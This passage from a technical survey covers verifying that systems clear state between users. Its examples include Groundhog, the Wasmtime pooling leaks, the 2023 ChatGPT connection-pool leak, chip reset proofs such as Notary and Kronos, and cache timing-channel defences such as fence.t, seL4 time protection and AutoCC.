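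In a preprint of the same work, Alzayat, Mace and colleagues (2022) report that the worst cases all involved JavaScript. One image-resizing function responded 54% more slowly, and the largest loss of throughput was 86%. This was partly because JavaScript's automatic memory clean-up depends on elapsed time, and each restoration returned the clean-up routine to an old state. But one Python program ran faster with Groundhog because the restoration also undid a memory leak that had been slowing it down.

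Groundhog requires that a process handle one request at a time and that no request rely on memory left by another, as is the case on serverless platforms. A serving engine such as vLLM meets neither condition, because it works on many requests at once and keeps a prefix cache for later ones. Restoring the engine to an earlier state after one user's reply would destroy the requests still in progress. The method is better suited to the small programs that a model calls as tools than to the engine itself.

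It also restores only the process. Alzayat and colleagues mention that an attack had already been demonstrated through a temporary file directory shared by successive requests. They assume that access controls protect files and outside stores, and they do not let functions open their own network connections.

Groundhog has about 7,000 lines of C, has no formal proof, and trusts the Linux kernel. The kernel's marking of changed pages matters most, because Groundhog will not restore a changed page that lacks a mark. The researchers found a bug that made this marking inaccurate from kernel version 5.6 until version 5.12. They ran their own tests on version 5.4, which predates the bug.

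### Two leaks from Wasmtime's memory pool

A failure in Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly modules in isolation from one another, shows how a restored state can be safe for one module to inherit but unsafe for another. Wasmtime can reuse a pool of memory slots for successive modules. Most modules come with a heap image, the data their memory contains when they start. According to OSV's *Wasmtime may have data leakage between instances in the pooling allocator*, an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, Wasmtime reset a used slot to the previous module's heap image and left it there in case the same module came next.

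If the next module had no heap image of its own, Wasmtime left the old one in place. The new module could then read the previous module's initial data, but not what that module had written while running. In the notation for deterministic start, R(s) and R(t) differed whenever s and t came from modules with different images. When the second module ended, Wasmtime cleared the slot completely, but its records still listed the first image as present. If the first module then ran in that slot again, there was no memory where its data should have been, and the host program could crash.

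The CVE Program's *Wasmtime vulnerable to data leakage between instances in the pooling allocator* (2022) lists the flaw as CVE-2022-39393 and rates it 8.6 out of 10. An accidental leak was unlikely because the pooling allocator is off by default and modules without a heap image usually have to be written by hand. But an attacker who can submit modules can write one.

*Wasmtime leaks data between pooling allocator instances* (OSV, 2026) describes another leak from the same pool under different conditions. Wasmtime's compiler can omit checks on memory addresses when hardware protection is supposed to stop any access beyond the module's memory. This protection works only if the pool resets the access permissions when it reuses a slot. The compiler and the pool used different rules to decide whether the protection was needed. Under an unusual combination of settings, the compiler omitted the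 checks and the pool skipped the reset, so a module could read beyond its own memory and find the previous module's data. The flaw received a severity score of 2.3.

Both leaks came from an optimisation that skips part of a reset when the software treats it as unnecessary. Groundhog also skips part of the reset by restoring only the marked pages. A proof about such a system has to cover the rule for skipping as well as the code that clears the state. A reset that always clears everything is slower but needs no such rule.

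### The ChatGPT connection-pool leak

In the ChatGPT leak of March 2023, a server reused a connection after an interrupted request. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that its servers kept user information in Redis, a fast data store, and reached it through a shared pool of connections. A server took a connection from the pool, sent a request, read the response and put the connection back.

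Suppose the server asked for Alice's account details, then cancelled her request before reading the answer. The connection went back into the pool with the answer still waiting. If Bob's request used that connection next, it could receive Alice's details. In most cases the answer was the wrong type and Bob saw an error, but if both requests expected the same type of data, the server accepted Alice's details as Bob's.

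At 1 a.m. Pacific time on March 20, OpenAI made a change that caused a surge in cancelled requests. Some users then saw titles from other people's chat histories. Over a nine-hour window, the bug may also have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. These included names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers.

Overwriting freed memory would not have prevented this, because the waiting answer was live data that the server had not yet read. Restoring the process might have preserved the fault, because the restored records would have listed the connection as idle while the operating system still held Alice's answer. The server needed a rule for cancelled requests, such as closing the connection, even though it would then have to open another. A specification that covers only completed requests would miss the bug.

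Besides correcting the library, OpenAI added a check that the data returned from Redis belongs to the user who asked for it. The check stops the wrong data from reaching the user whatever the cause, although it doesn't clear any state. It is also easier to verify than the whole connection library, provided that every stored item is labeled with the right owner.

### The cost of clearing a GPU

The choice between these mechanisms affects clearing time most for GPU memory. According to NVIDIA's specifications, an H200 accelerator has 141 GB of memory and can transfer 4.8 TB a second. Overwriting all of it therefore takes at least 141 / 4,800 seconds, or 29 milliseconds. Reading it back to check would take at least another 29 milliseconds.

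A single request uses much less. Llama 3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each stores eight keys and eight values per token. Each key or value is 128 two-byte numbers, so a token takes 32 × 16 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 128 KiB. A request of 8,192 tokens fills 1 GiB, which the GPU can overwrite in 0.22 milliseconds at best. Generating one token requires reading the model's weights, about 16 GB, which takes at least 3.3 milliseconds. Clearing the request's cache therefore takes about a fifteenth as long as generating one token.

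A fresh process has to load those weights again. The link between the H200 and the host computer carries about 64 GB a second in each direction, so copying the weights from main memory takes at least a quarter of a second. That is more than 8 times as long as overwriting all of the GPU's memory and about 1,100 times as long as overwriting the request's cache. Loading them from a drive that reads 7 GB a second takes more than two seconds.

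For a server that completes 50 such requests a second, clearing each request's cache would take about 11 milliseconds of every second, or 1% of the available transfer time. Overwriting the entire GPU after each request would require about 1.5 seconds of work every second, which is impossible even without reloading the weights, and would also erase other requests in progress. An engine that serves many users at once therefore has to clear selectively, and its engineers have to prove that its list of blocks is complete.

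The operator also loses the cached prefix, so if another request begins with the same 8,192 tokens, the GPU must process them again. At roughly two arithmetic operations per weight per token, this takes more than a tenth of a second even at the H200's peak speed, which is several hundred times as long as the overwrite.

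## Proving that a chip's reset clears the chip

Overwriting memory doesn't clear a processor's hidden registers, so a proof that a reset clears them has to start from the chip's RTL description. A research group at MIT published such a proof for the Notary hardware wallet in 2019 and later extended the method to a larger chip.

### What the reset pin leaves behind

A chip's reset pin sets the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction, to the start of the boot code. But the registers that programs calculate with may keep their old values. Moroze explains that connecting the reset signal to every register takes up silicon area, and that the processor works correctly without those connections.

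Switching off the power would clear the old data too slowly. According to Athalye and colleagues, a user changing from one wallet application to another would have to leave the device off for well over three minutes before the data decayed.

Notary therefore uses the pin for one clock cycle and then runs clearing code from read-only memory. The researchers verified a chip with a PicoRV32 processor, a small open-source design that runs RISC-V instructions. The chip also has 128 KB of main memory, two serial ports, a display connection and pins for buttons. Apart from the main memory, it has about 1,300 flip-flops, the one-bit storage elements that make up registers.

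### Running the boot code on unknown values

The proof starts with Yosys, an open-source circuit tool, which turns the RTL description into a function that advances the chip by one clock cycle. The verifier then gives every register and every word of memory its own symbol, so a single starting state represents everything an earlier program could have left behind.

The verifier applies the function once with the reset wire on. This fixes the program counter, which determines the first instruction because the contents of the read-only memory are also fixed. The verifier then turns the wire off and applies the function once for each cycle of the clearing code. An instruction that loads 0 into a register replaces that register's symbol with 0.

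Finally, the verifier uses the SMT solver to check whether two copies of the chip with different starting contents can still differ anywhere. If they can, the solver returns a counterexample. Otherwise, the reset clears the chip, and the verifier has also found how many cycles the reset takes.

Athalye and colleagues used these counterexamples to write the clearing code. They first ran the verifier with no clearing code, and it showed that the general registers, the instruction decoder and the button pins all kept old data. Adding instructions to zero the general registers also cleared the decoder, because the new instructions passed through it. The next run showed old data in the circuit that writes to memory. The researchers cleared this by writing a zero to address 0, which lies in read-only memory. The write has no effect that a program could detect, so a programmer who reads the code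 without studying the circuit might well delete it as a mistake. One more instruction cleared the button pins, and a loop cleared the main memory. The serial ports and the display connection needed no code because the reset pin had already cleared them.

The finished code has 58 instructions and runs for 3.6 milliseconds. Clearing a smaller main memory of 64 KiB, or 65,536 bytes, would take a 32-bit processor 16,384 store instructions, because each one clears four bytes. Notary's loop does sixteen stores, moves the address forward and jumps back, so it would run 1,024 rounds of 18 instructions, or 18,432 instructions in all. On Notary's chip, the whole reset takes about 5.5 cycles per store. At that rate, 64 KiB would take about 90,000 cycles, or 1.8 milliseconds.

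The verifier has to execute each of those cycles on symbolic values. The memory starts as 16,384 unknown words, and each store replaces one with 0. If the programmer ends the loop one word too early, the solver returns two starting states that differ only in the last word.

The researchers assume that the chip's input wires stay at fixed values throughout the reset, for instance with every button pin at 0. Their more general definition allows other inputs and lets the final state depend on them, but not on the state before the reset. They also assume that the manufactured chip behaves like its RTL description from the moment the reset begins, even if a malicious program was exploiting electrical faults to flip bits before then. The trusted computing base includes Yosys, the Z3 solver, the symbolic-execution library Rosette and 250 lines of the researchers' own code. It excludes the circuit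 description and the clearing code, since the proof would fail if either had a mistake that left old data behind.

Notary also has a separate chip that stores every application's keys and sends each application its own. The researchers did not verify that chip's software, so a bug there could still give one application another's key, even after a perfect reset. A complete switch between applications takes 134 milliseconds, including 127 to load the new program over a slow serial link.

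### Making the proof fast enough

Existing hardware verification tools can express deterministic start, but may take too long to prove it. In *rtlv*, Moroze, Athalye and colleagues compared their tool with SymbiYosys, a popular open-source verifier, on the PicoRV32 processor. SymbiYosys had not finished after 12 hours, while rtlv took 1.3 seconds. The clearing code ran for 104 cycles, which is too short to clear a large main memory, so the test mainly concerned the processor's registers.

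Both tools get their circuit model from Yosys but use it differently. SymbiYosys writes one formula for each cycle, relating the state before the cycle to the state after it, and gives the solver all the formulas together. It also needs two copies of the processor, so the solver has to handle 208 linked copies of the circuit's logic. The researchers measured SymbiYosys's running time and found that it grew exponentially with the number of cycles.

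The rtlv tool calculates each state from the previous one and simplifies it before calculating the next. For example, if a switch selects between two wires that both carry 0, the result is 0 whatever the switch's setting, so rtlv can discard the unknown setting. The solver receives only the final state. It finds one value that this state can have and then checks whether any other value is possible, which requires only one copy of the circuit. The running time grew linearly with the number of cycles.

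Clearing code suits this approach particularly well because the program is fixed, its jumps don't depend on unknown data, and almost all of the chip's state is constant by the end. Moroze and colleagues expect neither tool to perform well when most of a circuit's state stays unknown, so the comparison doesn't show that rtlv is faster for hardware verification in general.

Larger circuits also produce expressions that grow with every cycle and that the automatic simplifications miss. For example, if a is a single unknown bit, then "if a is 1, then 0, otherwise a" always equals 0, but Rosette has no rule for recognising this. The developer can give rtlv a hint that a register has only one possible value. The solver checks the hint, and if it is true, rtlv replaces the expression with that value. A wrong hint can slow the proof down or make it fail, but it can't make rtlv accept a faulty reset.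 This protection doesn't cover code that developers write themselves to transform the circuit's state, so they have to make sure that the transformation is valid. The researchers needed such code once, and included solver checks in it.

### A chip with several clocks

The researchers then tried a larger chip, MicroTitan, which Moroze assembled from parts of OpenTitan. It has a faster processor called Ibex, 8 KB of main memory, a serial port, a USB port and a port for SPI, a common link between chips. With about 4,300 flip-flops, it is roughly three times the size of Notary's chip. Moroze's thesis describes the complete proof, named Kronos.

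Notary's method doesn't work on MicroTitan, partly because MicroTitan has more than one clock. A single clock drives every register in Notary's chip, so "one cycle later" means the same thing everywhere. MicroTitan has four clock domains, which are groups of registers that share a clock signal. The processor and most of the chip form one domain, and the USB port forms another, with its own 48 MHz clock. The other two handle SPI input and output, and their clock comes from an outside device that can stop and start it at any time. The SPI registers might change a thousand times or not at all between two processor cycles, so no fixed sequence of steps describes the whole chip.

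Moroze solved this by treating each domain as a separate circuit. Values that cross from one domain to another count as outputs of the first and inputs of the second. When the verifier executes the processor's domain, it gives every register in the other domains a fresh unknown value after each cycle. This covers every possible clock speed, because the unknowns include all the values those registers could hold. They also include values the registers could never hold, so a proof may fail because of a situation that can't occur. But if the proof succeeds, the result holds for the real chip.

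Moroze proved that each domain's outputs depend only on inputs from outside the chip and on values that have arrived from other domains since the reset. It follows by induction that no value crossing between domains ever depends on the state before the reset. Immediately after the reset, the values that cross depend only on outside inputs, and each later value depends only on outside inputs and earlier values already known to be clean. The argument isn't circular, even though the processor and USB domains each rely on clean values from the other, because each step uses only values from earlier steps.

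This last argument is made only on paper. Moroze's published code runs separate proofs for the four domains and for the data buffers, but no program checks that these proofs together imply a theorem about the whole chip. Moroze points out this gap and suggests closing it with further formal proof. He also removed the circuit that switches off the processor's clock to save power, so the theorem doesn't cover the chip's sleep mode.

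### State that boot code can't clear

MicroTitan also has registers that software can reach only indirectly. One of them stores the address of an instruction while the processor waits for memory to deliver it. The read-only memory always responds immediately, so the processor never waits and the register keeps its old contents. Moroze's boot code therefore reads a word of data from the same memory, which delays the next instruction by a cycle and makes the processor overwrite the register.

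The serial port's receive buffer poses a similar problem, since it normally fills only when data arrives from outside. But the port has a test mode that connects its output to its input. The boot code switches this mode on and sends itself 32 bytes, which fills the send and receive buffers with harmless data. Moroze calls it somewhat lucky that the port has this mode. The boot code has 44 instructions and runs for 24,516 cycles, about half a millisecond.

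Some registers still hold old data when the boot code finishes, so the chip can't satisfy deterministic start. Moroze proved output determinism instead, with an argument like the one for the three-bit machine. For a data buffer, the verifier compares a copy that contains old data with a copy that contains zeros. Two pointers mark where the buffer's valid data begins and ends. The verifier assumes that the copies have the same pointers and the same valid entries, and proves that they still do one cycle later and that their outputs match. The other entries can differ indefinitely.

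The USB port's memory needs a more complicated argument, because both the processor and the port can write to it. The port could write old data back into an entry that the boot code had already cleared. Moroze therefore split the proof in two. While the boot code runs, the port's settings stay at their reset values, which prevent the port from sending the memory's contents. The verifier proves that the port never writes old data into the memory during this time. Once the boot code has finished, the memory is clean, so the next program can choose any settings.

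### The leaks that the proofs exposed

The original OpenTitan parts violated output determinism in four places. In the first, the SPI port could send a byte from its output buffer even when the buffer was empty. A device connected after the reset could read a byte intended for a different device.

The second violation involves the SPI input. Bits enter an eight-bit register one at a time, and a setting determines whether they enter from the left or the right. If a program reverses the setting after every bit, each new bit overwrites the previous one, and seven bits of old data remain for the program to read. OpenTitan's documentation tells programmers not to change the setting during a transfer, but the hardware didn't prevent it. Moroze is unsure whether a program could change the setting quickly enough. A proof that considers every possible program exposes such a case even if nobody has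 thought of the attack.

The third was a possible leak from the USB memory. Moroze could not determine whether it was exploitable. In the fourth, a two-bit register affected how long the USB port stayed in reset, so it revealed whether the reset wire had been on two cycles earlier. This one probably does not matter in practice.

Moroze also found that a program could read an old byte from the serial port's receive buffer. MicroTitan's boot code clears that buffer, but OpenTitan's developers accepted a change to the hardware anyway. All the data leaks came from the parts that communicate with other devices, so a proof about the processor alone would have missed them.

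Moroze's repairs added 76 lines to the circuit description, and no single change used more than 2% of the resources on the programmable chip he used for measurement. The proof of the processor's domain took 3 hours and 29 minutes, and the other proofs took about 13 minutes in total. Moroze and colleagues report that the MicroTitan verification finished in less than 100 minutes on a different computer.

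### Ordinary reset checks and asynchronous resets

Chip companies also check resets, but usually to make sure that the chip starts correctly. A typical industrial check confirms that each flip-flop with a specified reset value has that value after the reset, which finds missing or wrongly connected reset wires. The check would establish deterministic start if it covered every flip-flop and every memory cell. But it skips storage for which the designer never specified a reset value, and old data remains there. MicroTitan has 420 bits of such storage in its registers, besides the thousands of bits in its memories.

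An industrial check of this kind also ends with the reset itself, whereas Notary and Kronos need the boot code to finish clearing the chip. Moroze describes an earlier academic proof that comes closer to output determinism. In it, Lee and Sakallah showed that 41 bits without a reset value in an ARM Cortex-M0+ processor never affect its outputs. Their method doesn't model boot code, so it would reject MicroTitan, which leaks old data unless the boot code runs first.

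Asynchronous resets, which take effect as soon as the signal arrives without waiting for the clock, raise a separate difficulty when the signal ends. If it ends too close to a clock tick, a flip-flop may hover between 0 and 1 before settling, and neighbouring flip-flops may leave the reset in different cycles. Designers add a small circuit, called a synchroniser, that delays the end of the signal until it is safe. The two-bit register behind MicroTitan's fourth violation was part of such a circuit.

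An RTL description treats every signal as 0 or 1, so it cannot represent a flip-flop whose output is temporarily between the two. Moroze assumes that this never happens. Most academic work he found on chips with several clocks focuses on whether signals cross safely between clock domains, and doesn't try to prove a security property of the whole chip. A claim about a manufactured chip needs both evidence that signals cross safely and a proof of the security property. The rtlv tool doesn't directly support asynchronous resets. Engineers have to remove them or convert the circuit into an equivalent form, and one automatic conversion makes the model larger and the proof slower.

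### How the work grows with the chip

Moroze draws no formal conclusion about the complete OpenTitan, which has about 20,000 flip-flops, nearly five times as many as MicroTitan. The chip also has flash memory, which is supposed to keep data through a reset. A specification would have to state which of that data the next program may read, and Moroze leaves this as an open problem.

Memory size lengthens the proof more than the number of flip-flops does. Moroze estimates that giving MicroTitan as much main memory as Notary's chip would lengthen the proof from a few hours to hundreds of hours. Buffers are even harder to verify, because the time needed grows exponentially with the number of entries. A buffer with four entries of five bits took 25 seconds, while one with eight entries of eight bits took more than nine minutes.

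This approach can't simply be scaled up to a server. MicroTitan's main proof took about half a second per cycle, and clearing an H200's 141 GB of memory four bytes at a time would take about 35 billion stores. Even at one cycle per store, and with a circuit no more complex than MicroTitan, a rough extrapolation puts the proof's running time at more than 500 years.

The clearing loop does the same thing in every round, so a proof doesn't have to follow each round separately. It could show that if the first k words are zero before a round, then the first k + 1 words are zero after it. Induction would then cover a memory of any size. Moroze calls for this more abstract kind of reasoning, but neither Kronos nor rtlv provides it.

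### Leaks while the device runs

A proof about a reset does not cover what a device reveals between resets. Suppose a device releases a stored secret only to someone who enters the right PIN. Its replies have a fixed length, and an error message fills only the first few bytes. If the programmer forgets to clear the rest, the reply may contain whatever was in that memory before, possibly including the secret. Resetting the device before the next user would not prevent this leak, because the reply would already have been sent.

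*Formally Verifying Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (Athalye, 2024) addresses such leaks with a property called information-preserving refinement, which requires that a device reveal no more through its wires than its specification allows. The specification is a small program that defines the operations a user can call and what each returns. For a device that signs certificates, one operation stores a key and another returns a signature, but none returns the key. As with password checking, this device would not satisfy ordinary noninterference.

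The definition compares two worlds. In the real world, an attacker controls the device's input wires and reads its output wires in every clock cycle. In the ideal world, the attacker's wires lead to an emulator, a program that has to imitate the device without access to its secrets. The emulator can only call the operations in the specification. If the attacker can't distinguish the two worlds, the real wires reveal only what the attacker could have learned by calling those operations.

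Suppose a device with the PIN 1337 compares digits from left to right and stops at the first mismatch. It rejects 1234 slightly later than 0000, because the first digit of 1234 is correct. The specification returns the same error for both guesses. The emulator receives only this error, so it can't determine how long to wait before replying. No emulator can imitate this device, so the property can't be proved. If the device always takes the same time to compare PINs, the emulator can wait that long too, and the proof can succeed.

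This property can also rule out leaks from one user to the next. If no operation in the specification returns anything that depends on earlier calls, an earlier user's calls can't affect the emulator's signals. The real device's signals are identical, so those calls can't affect them either.

Athalye developed two tools for proving the property. Knox verifies a circuit together with the software that runs on it, using the same symbolic execution library as Notary. Parfait divides the work into two proofs. The first shows that the application's code matches the specification, and the second, done with Knox, shows that the chip running the compiled code matches the application. A theorem checked in the proof assistant Coq states that two such proofs can be combined. Because the second proof covers the compiled code, it also catches leaks that a compiler introduces. Athalye mentions one in Kyber,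 where the Clang compiler turned constant-time code into code whose timing depended on a secret.

Athalye used Parfait to verify a certificate-signing device built on the Ibex processor. The device has 2,300 lines of software and 13,500 lines of circuit description, and its specification has 40 lines. The proof excludes physical measurements such as power consumption and temperature. It also relies on three proof tools with no machine-checked connection between them, so someone has to confirm by hand that each tool proves what the next one assumes.

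The definition doesn't yet support specifications that make random choices. The signing device avoids random choices by using a secret key and a counter to compute the number each signature needs. Athalye's devices also use simple processors, and he expects processors that execute instructions out of order, such as Intel's high-performance designs, to need new techniques.

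## Proving that a shared processor leaves no timing trace

Notary can restart its chip before each new program because its user will wait a tenth of a second. Customers who share a server's processor can't wait that long. The operating system may switch between their programs every millisecond, which is less than a third of the time Notary's clearing code takes. A restart would also destroy the work of every program waiting for its turn. The operating system therefore saves each program's registers and prevents other programs from accessing its memory. However, the processor still holds microarchitectural state from the last program when the next one runs. The next program usually can't read this state, but the state affects how fast it runs.

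### One cache line

A cache holds copies of recently used memory close to the processor, in lines of, say, 64 bytes. Suppose a cache holds only one line. A spy program reads one of its own variables, which puts that variable's line in the cache. The operating system then switches to a victim program that has a secret bit. If the bit is 1, the victim reads some of its own memory, which replaces the spy's line. If the bit is 0, the victim reads no memory.

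When the spy runs again, it reads its variable and counts the clock cycles the read takes. If the value arrives after 3 cycles, the line was still in the cache and the bit was 0. If it takes 100 cycles, the processor had to fetch the line from main memory, so the bit was 1. The spy has read only its own data, so memory protection can't prevent this.

With a real cache, the spy fills every line with its own data and later measures how long it takes to read it all back. If the victim replaced s lines, the time grows by s × (t_miss − t_hit), where t_miss is the time for a slow read and t_hit the time for a fast one. With the numbers above, 50 replaced lines add 4,850 cycles. Similar attacks work on the branch predictor and on the TLB, a small cache of address translations.

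In *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core*, Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2020) measured timing leaks on a processor core called Ariane. Their victim program leaked its secret on purpose, which is the worst case, so a defence that stops it also stops accidental leaks through the same state. The data cache alone leaked about 1.7 bits each time the victim ran. With time slices of 1 millisecond, the victim runs 500 times a second, enough to leak a 1,024-bit key in just over a second.

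### Flush, partition and pad

Ge, Chothia and colleagues argued in *Time Protection* (2018) that operating systems should prevent programs from learning about each other through timing, as well as from accessing each other's memory. They built this protection into an experimental version of seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose existing security proofs cover stored data but not timing.

At every switch between customers, the kernel flushes the core's own state, including the smallest caches (L1), the TLB and the branch predictor. Flushing the larger caches too would take too long. On the Intel processor that Ge and colleagues tested, flushing the L1 caches took at most 27 microseconds, including the slowdown afterwards, and flushing all the caches took 520. With a switch every 10 milliseconds, the L1 flush uses about 0.3% of the processor's time and the full flush about 5%. Flushing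 also can't stop a spy that runs on another core at the same time as the victim and shares a cache with it.

The kernel partitions these larger caches instead of flushing them. An address determines which part of a cache can hold its data, so memory pages fall into groups, called colours, and pages of different colours never compete for the same cache lines. A cache of size S, with w possible places for each line and pages of size P, has S / (w × P) colours. The Intel processor's L2 cache has 256 KiB and w = 8, so with 4 KiB pages it has eight colours. The kernel could give four to one customer and four to another. The processor's L1 data cache has 32 KiB and w = 8, so it has only one colour and the kernel has to flush it.

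Kernel code leaves traces too. Ge and colleagues gave two programs separate cache colours but let them share one kernel. The sending program chose among requests that each brought different kernel code into the shared cache, and the receiving program learned an average of 0.79 bits per round, or 395 bits a second. When each program had its own copy of the kernel, the leak fell to less than a thousandth of a bit per round. The kernel must also block interrupts that belong to other programs. Otherwise a program could send a signal by setting a timer to interrupt the next program's turn.

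### How a flush can leak

The time a flush takes can reveal information about the data it is meant to clear. When a program writes to memory, many processors change only the copy in the cache. The line is then "dirty", and a flush has to write it back to the next cache. Ariane's L1 data cache has 2,048 lines of 16 bytes and doesn't hold dirty lines, but Wistoff and colleagues calculated the flush time for a version that does. If the next cache accepts 8 bytes per cycle, each dirty line takes two cycles, so a flush takes from 0 to 4,096 cycles. A program can send the number 1,000 by making 1,000 lines dirty. The next program then starts 2,000 cycles late, which it can detect by comparing the clock before and after its pause.

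Ge and colleagues measured this leak at 1.4 bits per observation on an Arm processor. They closed it by padding the switch, making the kernel wait until a fixed time has passed before it starts the next program. They set this time to 62.5 microseconds, well above the worst-case flush. Padding slowed their test programs by about 0.7% on the Intel processor and at most 0.4% on the Arm one. If the fixed time is shorter than the longest possible flush, the longest flushes still delay the next program and the leak remains.

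Random variation makes the measured leak slightly larger than zero even when nothing leaks. The researchers therefore shuffled their measurements to break any link between what the victim sent and what the spy saw, and calculated how large a leak appeared by chance. A result above this noise bound indicates a real leak, but a result below it doesn't prove that there is none.

On the Intel processor, some leaks stayed above the noise bound. Most were negligible, at less than a thousandth of a bit (a millibit), but the second-level cache still leaked 50 millibits, against a bound of 3.7. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the prefetcher, a circuit that guesses what a program will read next and fetches it early. Switching it off reduced the leak to 6.4 millibits, still above that test's bound of 4.1. They concluded that software can't provide full time protection unless the hardware lets it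 reset all hidden state like the prefetcher's.

### The fence.t instruction

Wistoff and colleagues added such a reset to Ariane as a new instruction, fence.t. Their first version marked every line of the L1 caches and the TLB as empty and reset the branch predictor's counters. The table shows how much information leaked through five kinds of state, rounded to whole millibits, with the noise bound in brackets. Without fence.t, every bound was below 1 millibit.

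| State | Without fence.t | First version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 data cache | 1,667 | 10 (6) | 33 (39) |
| L1 instruction cache | 1,905 | 8 (5) | 38 (39) |
| TLB | 409 | 5 (6) | 3 (8) |
| Branch predictor: destinations of jumps | 3,211 | 36 (59) | 28 (60) |
| Branch predictor: whether branches are taken | 3,771 | 45 (59) | 44 (61) |

The first version still leaked through both L1 caches, even though it had emptied them. When Ariane needs room for a new line, it uses a pseudo-random number generator to choose which old line to replace. The generator's position depends on earlier replacements and affects which of the next program's lines stay in the cache. The final version also resets this generator and two similar circuits, and all five results fall below the noise bound. But the bounds for the L1 caches are about 39 millibits. At 500 observations a second, a leak of that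 size would carry about 20 bits a second, so these measurements can't exclude a slow leak.

The researchers also tried to clear the data cache with existing instructions, by reading through a buffer large enough to replace its contents. After two passes, the cache still leaked 515.7 millibits, about 30% of the original leak. Much of this failure is due to pseudo-random replacement, because a new line may replace another new line instead of an old one. If the choice among eight places were truly random, a given old line would survive eight replacements about a third of the time.

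The failed attempt with two software passes was also much slower than fence.t. With cold caches, the usual case after another program has run, a switch took 1,180 cycles without any clearing, 1,502 with fence.t, and 51,877 with the software passes. At 1,000 switches a second on the 50 MHz test system, fence.t would take about 0.6% of the processor's time. Adding it changed the amount of logic in the circuit by less than 1%.

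*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (Wistoff and Schneider, 2022) compared three versions of the instruction on the same core, by then renamed CVA6. The most effective version erases everything in the core except the state that programs can access directly, so designers don't have to guess which hidden registers affect timing. It reduces performance by about 2%.

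### Proving time protection in Isabelle/HOL

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) aims to show that time protection works whatever programs the customers run. Modelling the processor in full and comparing two runs would be impractical. Processors can reorder memory accesses, and manufacturers rarely publish how caches choose which lines to replace. Even with those details, the model would be too complex to reason about.

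Their model therefore divides hidden state into two parts and adds a clock. Flushable state is everything the switch resets, such as the L1 caches and the branch predictor. Partitionable state is everything the kernel can divide between customers, such as the larger caches. The model doesn't specify how a memory access changes the flushable state, so it allows any change, including one that records a secret.

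For each kernel step, the model also has a set of touched addresses, which contains every location the step might access. If the kernel reads one entry in a table, the set may include the whole table. If the set is {1, 2}, the proof covers reading address 1 and then writing address 2, the same accesses in the opposite order, and accessing either address a hundred times. An overly large set does no harm as long as every address in it belongs to the running customer's partition.

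In the model, the choice of sequence may depend only on state that the running customer can observe: the flushable state, the customer's own partition, the clock, and any cache lines that shared kernel data can affect.

In two runs that differ only in customer A's secret, the processor switches from A to customer B. While A executes, the secret may affect the flushable state, A's partition and the clock. The flush then makes the flushable state identical in both runs, and padding makes the clock identical. A's partition may still differ, but B can't observe it. B therefore starts from the same observable state in both runs, so its memory accesses take the same time.

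In simplified form, the theorem is:

A kernel that satisfies noninterference still satisfies it when the model includes caches and a clock, provided that each step touches only addresses in the running customer's partition and every switch flushes and pads correctly.

The first condition is slightly stronger than ordinary noninterference because it also requires the touched addresses to be the same in both runs. Otherwise, the addresses themselves could leak a secret.

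Buckley and colleagues checked this theorem in Isabelle/HOL, but they had not yet proved that seL4 meets its conditions. The existing seL4 proofs contain well over a million lines, and hundreds of their lemmas rely on some kernel steps leaving the model's state unchanged. Recording which addresses the kernel touches changes that state even when the kernel only reads memory, so these lemmas need repair. Buckley and colleagues developed ways to repair them, but had made little progress on the proofs that connect the kernel's specification to its code.

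That connection matters because code can match its specification and still leak. In an example from Buckley and colleagues, a specification allows a random-number function to return any integer, so code that returns a secret integer satisfies it. The researchers expect their method to avoid this problem for memory accesses, because it proves the property for every permitted sequence of accesses and the code can produce only some of those sequences.

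The theorem also relies on several facts about the hardware:

- One operation resets all flushable state to a fixed value, and its duration depends only on state inside the core.
- Colouring really does separate the larger caches, so that the time to reach an address depends only on addresses that compete for the same lines.
- The kernel knows the longest possible time for a switch and can wait until that time has passed.
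- Only one core is in use, and it runs one program at a time. Many server processors instead run two programs on a core at once, a feature known as hyperthreading.

Work on the proof also exposed a mistake in the original design. Some kernel data has to be shared between customers, and Ge and colleagues had tried to hide its traces by reading all of it into the cache at each switch. Buckley and colleagues found that this doesn't guarantee the same cache contents every time, because they depend on the cache's replacement rule. They now expect to reduce the shared data to a small amount that the kernel always reads in the same order.

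The theorem assumes that customers never send each other messages. If A may send messages to B but not receive any from B, the time A needs to send one can depend on what B has left in its caches, so A can learn something about B. Buckley and colleagues leave this case to future work.

### Searching a circuit for state that survives a flush

*AutoCC* (Orenes-Vera, Yun and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that searches a circuit's RTL description for counterexamples to the claim that a flush resets everything. The tool compares two copies of the circuit, as in a check of output determinism, with the flush as the reset. Before the flush, the copies may run any programs with any inputs. The tool assumes that the operating system then gives both copies the same visible register values and that both finish their flush. After that, it searches for a cycle in which identical inputs produce different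 outputs.

The researchers applied AutoCC to the most thorough version of fence.t on CVA6 and did not expect to find anything relevant. The tool found three problems. In the first, a memory request already under way when the flush began left a valid line in the data cache after the flush finished. In the second, the circuit that looks up address translations could stop too early if an error occurred during a flush. In the third, leftover data from an invalid instruction-cache line affected which instruction came next. The researchers have since corrected the first two in CVA6's published code.

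Buckley and colleagues tested their kernel on a CVA6 core with fence.t and found every measured channel closed. Their theorem assumes that the flush resets all flushable state, so it does not apply to a core where a cache line survives the flush.

AutoCC also works on accelerators such as MAPLE, which fetches data from memory for a processor. MAPLE has a clean-up operation for use between programs, but AutoCC found two registers that it didn't reset. One holds the starting address of an array, and a program could choose that address according to a secret. In a simulation of the whole chip, the next program recovered a 32-bit secret in fewer than 6,000 cycles. The researchers changed MAPLE's circuit to reset both registers.

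AutoCC first found that one user's unfinished requests to an AES encryption accelerator could affect the timing of another user's. When the researchers required all requests to finish before switching users, AutoCC proved in five hours that no difference was possible.

Larger circuits often allow only a bounded proof, which covers runs up to a certain length. For Vscale, a small processor, AutoCC had covered 21 cycles when it reached its 24-hour limit. The three CVA6 problems took runs of 76 to 80 cycles to expose, so a search that ended at 70 would have missed all of them. To reach that depth, the researchers shrank CVA6's caches to 16 lines and left out its floating-point unit. The standard check also assumes that the flush ends in the same cycle in both copies, so it misses leaks that come from how long the flush takes. The user can find these by requiring the copies to agree from the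 start of the flush.

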